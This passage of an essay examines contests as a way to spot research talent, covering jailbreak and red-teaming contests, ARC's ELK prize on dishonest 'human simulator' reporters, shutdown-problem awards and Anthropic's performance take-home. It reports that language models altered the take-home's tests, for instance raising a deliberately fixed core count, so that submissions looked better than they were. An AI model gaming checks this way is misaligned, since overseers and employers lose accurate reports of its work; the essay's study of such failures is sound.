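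Other contests have asked for written reports. At the 2024 DEF CON convention, contestants received a language model and its model card, a document that describes what the model can do and how often it fails. They had to find flaws that the card did not cover. The winner worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that to earn the higher bounties, contestants needed hundreds of samples, rather than a single jailbreak, to show that the model misbehaved more often than the card implied.

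Contestants need this many samples because a failure rate measured on a small sample could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model's card lists a refusal rate of at least 95% for harmful requests, and a contestant finds that the model complies with 10%. In a sample of 20, that is two failures, and a model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% would fail at least twice 26% of the time. In a sample of 200, it is 20 failures, and the same model would fail at least that often only about 0.3% of the time. Research needs people who know this, but the number of breaks a contestant finds doesn't measure it.

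The winning entry showed that the model would give legal advice, which its safeguards should have prevented, and would describe laws that did not exist. The judges first asked for more evidence, so the winner increased the number of test questions from eight to 20. The organisers then added a warning to the model card. The exchange with the judges would have been as informative to a recruiter as the result, because it showed how the contestant responded to criticism.

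OpenAI used written reports on a larger scale in August 2025. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, for previously unreported vulnerabilities in its model gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. Each team could submit up to five vulnerabilities. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), judges gave each finding up to ten marks each for severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight, and also marked the clarity of the whole report.

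Suppose a contestant uses ad hoc probing to find a serious new flaw that could affect millions of people, and can reproduce it only by adjusting things by hand. Under the rules, the flaw earns 5 marks each for severity, breadth and novelty, 1 for reproducibility and 0 for insight, for a total of 16 if the judges add them up. If the contestant had found the same flaw by systematic search and fully scripted the demonstration, it would earn 5 for reproducibility and 2 for insight, raising the total to 22. A contest that counts breaks would score both entries the same.

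The novelty mark is harder to defend as a measure of a contestant's ability. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known. A contestant could therefore find a vulnerability independently and lose marks because someone else had found it first.

More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), but they submitted only about 600 entries. Reading each entry for 20 minutes would take about 200 hours. The seven judges included researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which all hire for AI safety. Having these researchers read their work may have helped some of the best entrants more than an interview would have.

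The known high finishers were not obscure, though. One of the ten winners was Holistic AI, an AI governance company. MCML's finalist, Shuo Chen, belonged to an established professor's research group. People who already know how to do research can more easily write a report with scripts, statistics and a clear argument. The Melbourne lawyer might have done badly in this contest, even though they could have learned to write one.

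### What a good attacker has shown

A high place in a jailbreaking contest is good evidence of persistence. In the 2025 contest, one break took 29 attempts on average. At that rate, 924 breaks would take about 27,000 attempts, or 900 a day for a month. The leaders were surely more efficient, but even if they needed only a quarter as many attempts per break, they would have made more than 200 a day. Research needs people who keep going after repeated failure, though it may not reward them within days, as contests do.

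When people can enter repeatedly, persistence can also look like skill. Cody Ho, a Stanford student, entered DEF CON's 2023 contest five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. If luck follows a bell curve, the best of five equally skilled attempts will on average beat a single attempt by 1.16 standard deviations of luck. Ho may well have been the best player, but an organiser who wants to compare people should give everyone the same number of tries or use each person's average score.

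The contests also test adversarial thinking, the habit of asking how a safeguard could fail instead of whether it usually works. Researchers who design safeguards need this habit, and conventional interviews rarely test it. Success probably also shows a good feel for how models respond. But a contestant can reach the top of the leaderboard by trying many variations and keeping the ones that succeed, without being able to explain why any of them worked.

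Croft distinguishes casual jailbreaking from red teaming, in which people plan attacks with a clear goal, document the failures and help developers fix them. In its 2026 advertisement for red team engineers, Gray Swan asks for "thorough reporting skills" and a strong technical background as well as a talent for finding weaknesses. Its leaderboard directly measures only the talent for finding weaknesses.

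In one Kaggle entry, Charles Ye and a teammate found a way past the model's safeguards, then trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to test their explanation of why it worked. Durner writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the finding carried over to another OpenAI model. An alignment team would learn far more about the pair from their analysis than from how many times they fooled the model.

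Repairing a failure is a separate task, and none of these contests scored it. The easiest way to stop an attack is to make the model refuse more, which also makes it refuse harmless requests. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes rewarded people for spotting such refusals, but not for fixing them. An organiser with ten finalists could give each one an open-weight model and one of that finalist's own successful attacks, and ask for a fix that stops the attack while the model still answers a set of ordinary questions.

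## Research proposals as tests

Writing a research proposal is closer to alignment research than finding a flag or tricking a chatbot is. But proposals have no answer key, so a contestant's result depends on the judges' opinions as well as on the idea. The best-documented contest of this kind is the one on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022.

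### The guarded diamond

ARC imagined an AI model operating the traps and sensors of a vault that holds a diamond. The owners can't follow what the model does, so they judge it by whether a camera still shows the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the owners will approve of the model's work if a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

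One part of the model, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show, which requires information about the photograph. ARC wanted a way to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully from the predictor's information. The owners can train the reporter on cases that they understand themselves, but two very different reporters would give the same answers in all of those cases. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. They differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If the owners make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator will copy it and score better than the direct translator.

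ARC treated the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. For example, a builder might penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that it is simpler to look up the diamond's position than to imitate a human mind. The breaker could reply that the predictor might represent the room atom by atom. The honest reporter would then have to consult an entry for every atom in the diamond, so imitating a person might be simpler. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a predictor is likely, because ARC wanted a strategy that would work in the worst case.

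To win, a contestant had to make one good move as the builder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed nine features of a possible world that together defeated every strategy it knew of. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that could be defeated only by adding a new feature, and up to $50,000 for a promising proposal it had not considered. Someone who sent in several proposals would receive roughly the prize that the best one deserved. ARC also invited "dumb questions" and offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on the right track.

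### One proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks, a mathematics PhD student, won $20,000, the most that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for a proposal. ARC's *ELK prize results* credits Marks with the strategy of requiring the reporter to be continuous.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond while putting up a screen that shows a film of it. The screen takes a second to go up the first time, and on each later attempt it takes half as long as on the one before. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A person watching would conclude that the diamond was gone in the first nine cases and safe in the tenth. The human simulator gives the same answers, so its answer changes abruptly even though the tenth theft hardly differs from the ninth, while the direct translator reports a theft in all ten cases.

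This suggests penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. If "safe" counts as 1 and "stolen" as 0, the penalty is the difference between a reporter's answers in two similar cases. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the human simulator's penalty is 1 and the direct translator's is 0, so training favours the honest reporter.

But the training process has no direct measure of how much the world has changed. The simplest substitute is how much the predictor's internal state has changed, and ARC's counterexample shows how this can fail. The predictor might store its information as sentences, and in two cases where the screen is already up, those sentences might differ by one word: "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is not in the room". The internal states are almost the same, but the direct translator has to answer 1 in one case and 0 in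 the other, so its penalty is 1. The camera shows the same film both times, so the human simulator answers 1 twice and its penalty is 0, which means training favours the dishonest reporter.

One possible fix is to make the predictor learn a smoother representation of the world. But a tiny change in a ball's momentum can decide whether it rolls over a ridge or back down, which changes where it ends up a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided such problems.

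The proposal won despite failing, because ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. It showed recruiters that Marks could find a difference between the two reporters and turn it into something a program could measure. Its failure is little reason to doubt Marks's ability, since none of ARC's own strategies had survived either.

### Whom ARC hoped to find

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207* described the contest as "secretly" an attempt to get people learning about ARC's ideas and to see whether they suited alignment research, perhaps with job offers to follow. Mark Xu, one of ARC's two researchers, said that someone who had a fairly technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, but had not really engaged with alignment before would be a good fit if they could understand the question in 10 to 20 hours and reach a plausible answer in about 10 more. He wanted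 a decent proposal within two to eight hours from people who had already thought about alignment a lot. He did not think missing these times showed that someone would make a poor researcher.

By Xu's standard, the same proposal can be strong evidence about one person and weak evidence about another. Thirty hours is good for a newcomer but slow for an experienced researcher. The prizes depended on the proposals, so the list of winners doesn't show who met the standard. To find out, ARC would have had to ask the winners about their backgrounds and how many hours they spent, and trust their answers.

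ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered. A newcomer who independently arrives at one of ARC's ideas has shown that they can think as its researchers do, even if the proposal gives ARC no new ideas. ARC's rules allowed prizes for such proposals.

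The standard for a prize also changed during the contest. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample, which later entrants then had to overcome as well. An idea that would have won in early January might have won nothing in February. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists seven awards for the first 30 proposals, or 23%. If the final totals include that round, the other 167 proposals won 25 prizes, or 15%. The early entrants may have been stronger, but ARC acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It also warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal".

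### What the winners did next

Marks is the person the contest most plausibly discovered. Marks's personal web page, *Samuel Marks*, describes a Harvard PhD in an abstract area of number theory, completed in May 2023, followed by postdoctoral research on the inner workings of language models. According to MATS's profile, *Sam Marks*, Marks joined the fellowship's summer 2022 cohort, a few months after the ELK contest, and now leads a safety research team at Anthropic. A CV in number theory would have given an AI safety organisation little reason to get in touch. But someone who enters a contest like ELK is already interested in alignment, and Marks might have applied to MATS without the contest.

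Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, Hilton has a PhD in set theory and worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback before joining ARC and becoming its executive director. Paul Christiano returned to that post in 2026 and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research, as Christiano reports in *Returning to ARC*. Hilton is the clearest case of a winner who went on to work for the organiser. The contest may have helped ARC and Hilton find out that they suited each other, but ARC could have found Hilton without it, because the OpenAI job would have stood out on any CV.

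The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now lists five full-time researchers, and Hilton is the only one it named among the ELK winners. The list leaves out anyone who joined and later left. After the contest, ARC also held an ordinary hiring round for researchers with a theoretical background, which it paused in January 2024, so it evidently did not think a contest could replace one.

Several other winners were already known in the field. Abram Demski had shared a first prize in an earlier alignment contest. Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had proposed ideas for ELK before the contest opened, and ARC paid them for those retroactively. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He had little formal technical training, which suggests contestants did not need much. But he had talked with Christiano about AI safety many times, an advantage most outsiders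 lack.

These careers can't show how much difference the contest made, because talented people who were interested in alignment would often have done well anyway. A better test would compare people who narrowly won a prize with people who narrowly missed one. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, so the two groups were probably about equally able. If the winners were much more likely to be working in the field five years later, the prize would probably be the reason.

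### A prize that ran short of entrants

The older AI Alignment Prize was broader than ELK and accepted any good new work on alignment. The table lists the number of entries, the number of awards and the prize money for each round, all from LessWrong, and adds the average prize money per entry. LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, although the four rounds add up to $60,000.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
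| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

As entries fell, the average reward for entering rose more than fivefold. If people had been entering mainly for the money, this increase should have brought some of them back. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling.

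In the discussion that followed, one of the organisers put the decline down to the novelty wearing off and the prize offering too little money and prestige. The organiser thought that ten times the money might bring in more entries, but that most of the extra ones would be bad. The organiser saw more prestige as the real solution, but the organisers had none to give. They also said that the main burden of running the prize was the time it took. Finally, they stopped because it wasn't fun to work on a project that didn't grow.

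Another explanation, given by some readers, was that the winning entries looked so polished that beginners saw no point in competing. Alexander Turner, who shared the top prize in round four, had felt this way in round two and might have given up if the prize had been his only motive. One reader complained that the prize mostly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway. Another replied that this was to be expected at first if a few people do most of the best research. Newcomers, this reader argued, would put in the effort only once they could count on the prize continuing, which would mean the organisers stopped too soon.

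Turner's case falls somewhere between finding a newcomer and rewarding an existing researcher. A reader had suggested that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to concentrate on it. Turner replied that the winning round-three work, on limiting an AI's side effects, had taken 5 to 10 hours a week alongside coursework and research on molecule design. An organisation that looked only at Turner's main research would have missed this work. But Turner had developed the idea for an application to an AI safety research centre, so the prize did not bring Turner into the field.

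By the end of the discussion, an organiser had concluded that the money would do more good bringing in new people. The organiser thought a competition was probably the wrong way to do this, because beginners need gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better. A subsidy may be better for training people, but it wouldn't show who was good at the work.

### From a student contest to AI Alignment Awards

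In 2022 Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez were planning a contest to find bright school and university students with no training in machine learning. *$500 bounty for alignment contest ideas* offered up to $500 for a question that could be explained in a few sentences or pictures and answered in a few hours or several hundred words. Wasil and Jimenez hoped the answers would show whether a contestant noticed the hard parts of a problem or assumed them away.

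They liked Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of how to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and then do nothing else. But they worried that contestants would get lost in molecular biology. Few answers short of solving the whole alignment problem would have been impressive, so nearly everyone might have scored zero. They thought ELK was accessible and good at drawing out people's reasoning, but it took a long time and focused on ARC's own approach to alignment.

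Wasil and Jimenez went on to run AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022 with funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Neither announcement mentions the other project, but the awards look like a version of the student contest for a wider public. Nate Soares, who advised on the awards and judged entries, had pointed out that the strawberry question combines two difficulties: directing a capable AI towards a chosen objective, and keeping it cautious and willing to be shut down. The awards had a contest on each. One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the shutdown problem, which is how to make sure a powerful AI system doesn't resist being turned off. Both contests were open to everyone, and the organisers said they were mainly aimed at people who had never done alignment research.

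Entrants began with a 500-word proposal, and the organisers often asked the promising ones for more. An early version of the rules, later replaced, gave 25% of the marks for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal would help and 25% for explaining its limitations. Entries needed 85% to reach the senior judges, so even one with full marks on the first two criteria needed 10 of the 25 marks for limitations. This scoring rewarded people who looked for flaws in their own ideas, much as ELK contestants had to think like the breaker.

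The results came out in July 2023. AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave five honourable mentions of $1,000 each and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The main prizes totalled $61,000, although the advertising had mentioned up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and a proposed way round them. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a shorter result, which shows how much a few lines of mathematics can reveal about an entrant. Snyder considered two conditions that seem reasonable for an agent that should pursue its goal without caring whether it gets shut down:

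- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one that achieves more on average.
- If one action achieves more than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions make shutdown more or less likely.

Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy both without having circular preferences. The proof uses a choice between four actions. These numbers produce such a circle:

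| Action | Chance of shutdown | Achieved if shut down | Achieved if not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

A and B make shutdown equally likely, so the agent prefers A for its higher average. It prefers C to D for the same reason. But B achieves more than C whether or not shutdown happens, and D likewise achieves more than A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Anyone claiming to have solved the shutdown problem has to say which condition they give up. A judge can check the argument in minutes, which makes a proof much safer evidence than a paragraph of promising ideas, but few alignment problems are precise enough to allow a proof.

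A recruiter can learn more from the judges' comments than from the prize money. John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, had an unusually strong grasp of one part of the goal misgeneralisation problem, but that the proposal wasn't particularly promising. An organisation that would pass over this entry as a solution might still contact Ruthenis about a research job.

Ruthenis had also won a prize in the ELK contest. Winning in both contests, with different judges and different problems, suggests that they measure something lasting, although it may partly be familiarity with the field. Another winning team included Ethan Perez, who was already an adviser to the project, so the organisers gave the $6,000 to the other three members. At least two of the seven main prizes therefore went to entries involving people already known in the field.

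### The argument over judges and money

When the awards opened, some machine-learning researchers objected to the choice of judges. One critic looked up their publications and found that the four judges had one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them. The critic expected the judging to be good, but thought an outsider would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't persuade one senior researcher to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed, and expected the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community to look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He thought this would cancel out much of the benefit even if the contest was fair. Bowman was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had a more precise scoring system,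 a larger and more varied panel, and reviewers from outside the panel.

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who were among the few people to have thought hard about these particular problems. Lauro Langosco was first author on the first paper about goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author on a foundational paper about shutdown. The organisers considered the judges' credentials reasonable, if not outstanding, and said that several machine-learning researchers had given feedback before the launch without calling the contest extremely weird. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, other things being equal, but thought nobody had defined the core problems of alignment well enough to score answers precisely. They also had not designed the contest to attract established researchers. The first critic was unconvinced, and guessed that more than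 60% of the people in their lab would react badly if they looked up the judges.

The organisers' last point is a good answer for entrants, since a student is unlikely to check how many conference papers the judges have published. But newcomers who win also need to show the prize to universities or companies, which will give it little weight if they have never heard of the judges. The AI Alignment Prize had already suffered from a lack of prestige, and one or two better-known judges would have been an easy way to add some.

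A researcher who had written several papers on shutdown raised a different problem, which was that Soares and Wentworth might undervalue more modest proposals because both believed alignment needed an entire scientific revolution. The researcher wrote that this had become a minority view in AI safety. The researcher also considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved and wanted essays on how to make companies use the solutions, while another commenter doubted that it was solved at all. If experts disagree this much about what remains to be done, a contestant's score depends heavily on who reads the entry.

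Adding more judges helps less if they all think alike. Suppose each judge's scores predict later research with a validity of 0.3. Four judges whose scores correlate at 0.8 have a combined validity of 0.33, by the formula used earlier for combining several problems. If their scores correlate at only 0.3, the combined validity is 0.44. This assumes that each judge is equally good alone, which would not be true of somebody who knows little about the problem. The researcher who raised the problem knew it well and offered to join the panel. The organisers asked for an email with more details and said they would consult their advisers.

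### When a model can write the proposal

A language model can now draft a research proposal in minutes, so ARC's rule against paying for quantity would do little to protect a contest like ELK. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of surviving the known counterexamples, someone who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, even if they don't understand any of them. ARC has also published the main winning strategies and their weaknesses, so a new contest would need a new problem.

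With AI, judges face more entries, and the weak ones are harder to recognise. Suppose 200 people enter, 40 of them capable, and the judges pass half of the capable people and 5% of the rest. They pass 28 people, of whom 20 (71%) are capable. Now suppose that AI draws in another 400 people who aren't capable, and improves weak entries so much that 20% of them pass. The judges then pass 132 people, of whom the same 20 (15%) are capable.

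These numbers are invented, but hacking contests already face the same problem, as RITSEC's disqualifications in 2026 showed. A research proposal is even easier to give to a model than a hacking challenge, because no server or flag shows that the answer works. Proofs are easier to check, but models that can solve most olympiad problems could probably also find a proof like Snyder's.

ARC has changed what it asks for. When it launched its estimation challenge in 2026, Hilton and colleagues described its earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". The new contest has a definite measure of success, but it still pays for ideas as well as scores. According to AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, the second phase awards $80,000 to the three best scores and $20,000 to the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC judges partly from a written explanation.

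The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe how it handles explanations that a language model may have written. ARC expects to read the explanations for the highest-scoring entries first, so the automatic score reduces how much it has to read. Contestants must disclose how much they used language models for the code and the text. If they are unsure why their code works, they must say so, for example by noting that a model gave the explanation and they did not check it. If ARC notices dubious claims stated with confidence, it may skip the entry.

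These rules don't show whether a contestant could have found the method alone, but they do test whether people can distinguish what they understand from what a model has told them. ARC's researchers need this ability because they already use AI extensively. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate the organisation's technical work, and advertises for someone to lead the automation. Christiano also thinks that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" for some time, even as they speed up other work. If so, people who can judge a new research idea will still be scarce, but a well-written proposal will no longer be enough to identify them.

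A live follow-up, like the one suggested for hacking contests, would fit ARC's game between builder and breaker well. The organiser could give the entrants with the best 20 proposals a counterexample they had not seen, and ask them to repair their proposal or explain why it can't be repaired. Someone who had worked through the problem would have something to say even if the repair failed.

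## Engineering challenges in which AI help is allowed

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described in detail what happened when they set an engineering task and let people use AI to solve it. Anthropic uses its take-home test to find performance engineers, and OpenAI used Parameter Golf to find junior machine-learning researchers. Neither was looking for safety researchers, so these cases are poor evidence about who would do well in alignment research. They are much better evidence about how to design such challenges, because both companies had to work out what a score meant once an AI agent could produce a good one.

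### A chip that exists only in software

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains how he built Anthropic's test in two weeks and then had to keep rebuilding it. Candidates get a slow program for an imaginary AI chip, simulated in Python. They rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic unit of time) as possible. Its output has to stay the same, so software can mark the work by checking the output and counting the cycles.

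*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) lists what the chip can do in one cycle: up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, six more that each handle eight numbers at once, two reads from memory and two writes. The starting program uses almost none of this capacity. Suppose a program needs 300 ordinary arithmetic operations and 100 reads. Done one at a time, they take 400 cycles. Packed as tightly as possible, the arithmetic takes 25 cycles and the reads take 50, so the program finishes in 50 if the two overlap completely. Because the reads take longer, the program can then get faster only by using a method that needs fewer of them.

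The real task, in which many inputs each follow a path down a branching tree, has a long series of such bottlenecks. Hume wanted the score to depend on many steps rather than a single insight, which reduces the role of luck. He also wanted enough depth that even strong candidates would not finish, which avoids a ceiling effect. He kept deep learning out of the problem because most performance engineers had never worked on it and could learn it on the job.

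Candidates had four hours, worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and could use AI. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume wanted conditions like those of the job and expected a longer problem to be hard for a model to finish alone.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. One person in the first batch scored far above everyone else. Soon after joining, he worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Hume says their test results gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

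The graduates are the most encouraging part for a talent search, because their CVs showed little experience. But Hume is judging his own test, and he reports on people who did well and got the job. Nobody knows how the low scorers would have performed, and he gives no correlation between scores and later performance at work.

### Three versions in two years

By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This did limited damage, because a test can still identify the best candidates if enough of them can beat the agent. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, the employer wants the best 20, and anyone can submit an agent's solution instead of their own. If the agent is as good as the median entrant, half the entrants tie at its score, but the employer can still rank the top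 20. If only ten people can beat the agent, the employer has to choose the other ten from 990 people with the same score. If nobody can beat it, all 1,000 can get the same score, and the employer can't tell who is best.

Claude Opus 4 beat almost all the human results on Hume's four-hour test, though the test could still distinguish the very best candidates. Hume used the model to find where it began to struggle and started version 2 there, so candidates no longer spent time on work that Claude could do. The new starting program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth as many as the slow one that Anthropic later published. He also added features to the chip, and he cut the time limit to two hours because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks.

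Version 2 lasted several months, until Hume watched Claude Opus 4.5 reach the passing score in under an hour. The model then stopped, concluding that the chip's memory could not supply data any faster. Most people reach the same conclusion. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets around this limit, and within two hours it had matched the best score by a human, who had also relied heavily on Claude.

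A public leaderboard gives every entrant this hint by showing what scores are possible. If the organiser hides the scores until the end, entrants have to judge for themselves whether an apparent limit is real, which was the only thing Opus 4.5 failed to do in those two hours.

For the third version, Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic. It involved rearranging a grid of data without making the chip's memory units wait for each other. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule out the shortcut, but the model still solved it once he gave it more time to think. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, so the model had probably seen plenty of relevant material in training.

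He then gave up on realism and made the third version a set of puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players write tiny programs with a severely limited set of instructions. The shortest program wins, so candidates need tricks that no sensible engineer would use at work, such as storing information in the program's current position. Hume provides no debugging tools because he wants to see whether candidates build their own or ask a model to do it.

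Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle the test's designer tried on it. Early human scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of the designer's most capable colleagues beat every candidate. These results are better evidence than success stories about hires because they also cover people Anthropic didn't employ. It is less obvious that the test helps find outsiders. If scores always matched past work, an employer could just read CVs, so the test is useful only when the two disagree and the test is right.

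### The public challenge to beat 1,487

In January 2026 Anthropic published the original problem, with the newer version of the chip and no time limit. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at launch, could email their code and a CV. *Anthropic performance takehome*, by trirpi, reports that the public version starts at 147,734 cycles, so reaching the threshold requires making the program 99 times as fast.

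The table lists models' results. Those for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from Hume. The others come from Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which explains a leaderboard that began as a community project.

| Model | Working time | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | Not given | 1,790 (about the best human score in 2 hours) |
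| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Anthropic (2026) warned that none of the first-day solutions below 1,300 cycles was valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. For example, a model might write a program that uses several processor cores, which the simulator supports, and, when this brought no improvement, change the setting that Anthropic had deliberately left at one core, as if it were a mistake. The entrants evidently had not checked these programs. Paradigm's leaderboard avoids the problem by running each submission's instructions on Paradigm's own copy of the simulator, with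 nine new sets of random data, and counting the worst result.

Valid entries soon passed the threshold too. Battistela's *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a solution that took 1,158 cycles and ranked only 32nd on a public leaderboard at the time. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo reports understanding nothing in the files at first, then using a chatbot as a teacher and getting down to 1,474 cycles. An employer might be very keen to meet someone who can learn a field that fast, but couldn't tell from the cycle count alone whether the person had learned it or let the chatbot do the work.

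George Hotz, who runs the small AI firm behind the software library tinygrad, used the same challenge differently. He reached 1,340 cycles with a fairly general version of the library and, according to Baidya, offered an interview to anyone who could beat that with "a beautiful PR", meaning a change to the library good enough to keep. The offer requires code that other people can read and maintain, which a cycle count doesn't measure, but Hotz's firm has to read the submissions.

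Fable 5 reached 999 cycles, so anyone with access to the model could probably clear the original threshold by asking it to, which makes the threshold nearly meaningless as a test of a person. Paradigm warns that its model results are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Contestants had also published detailed solutions by February, so a later model may have learned from them. Anthropic says only that the best human result is substantially below 1,363 cycles, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

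The cycle count may not fall much further in any case. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, by corsix, describes the remaining work at around 1,000 cycles as a search through a vast number of ways to choose and schedule instructions so that nearly every part of the chip is busy in every cycle. A computer is better suited to this search than a person.

No published result shows whether the third version still works against newer models. Hume's article gives only its result against Opus 4.5, even after Anthropic edited the page in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), published at the end of that month, has nothing newer. Anthropic hasn't released the puzzles, so outsiders can't try them on later models. The original lasted more than a year and version 2 lasted several months. Given how much better models have become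 since January, it would be surprising if the same puzzles still separated the best candidates from Claude.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's contest ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 and set a research problem. Contestants had to train the best language model they could in at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 MB. OpenAI supplied the text, a working baseline model and the scoring program, and the cloud company Runpod donated computing time.

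The score was bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave probability p to the piece that actually came next, that piece costs −log₂ p bits. Adding up the costs and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all pieces)/(number of bytes).

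A correct four-letter piece with a probability of 1/16 counts as 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte, since a plain English letter takes up one byte. Lower scores are better. Contestants could choose how to divide the text into pieces, and long pieces are harder to guess than short ones, so scores per piece would not have been comparable.

The baseline scored 1.2244 and the winner 1.0565, according to Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. If the models were used for compression, the baseline would shrink a 1,000-kilobyte file to about 153 kilobytes and the winner to about 132.

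OpenAI wanted recruits as well as results. Top performers might get job interviews, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*, the company planned to hire a few junior researchers that June, including students and olympiad winners. Inc.'s *What leaders can learn from OpenAI's hiring challenge* gives Will DePue as an example of the kind of person it had in mind. He dropped out of college, learned much of his machine learning from YouTube, and now runs a research team at OpenAI.

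More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, published in May, says the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. Agents helped people set up experiments, read unfamiliar code and test ideas, which presumably opened the contest to more people, including those like DePue. The agents also made it harder to work out who had contributed what.

All the code was public, so anyone could start from the current best entry. The best score fell to 1.1228 within five days of the launch, and a newcomer who copied that entry on day six would have had 61% of the winner's total improvement over the baseline without contributing anything new. OpenAI limited this by checking that each entry on the main leaderboard had set a record when it was submitted, so a recruiter can look at how much each person added. But the best score improved by 0.102 in the first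 five days and by only 0.066 in the remaining five weeks, so a small gain in April may have taken more skill than a large one in March.

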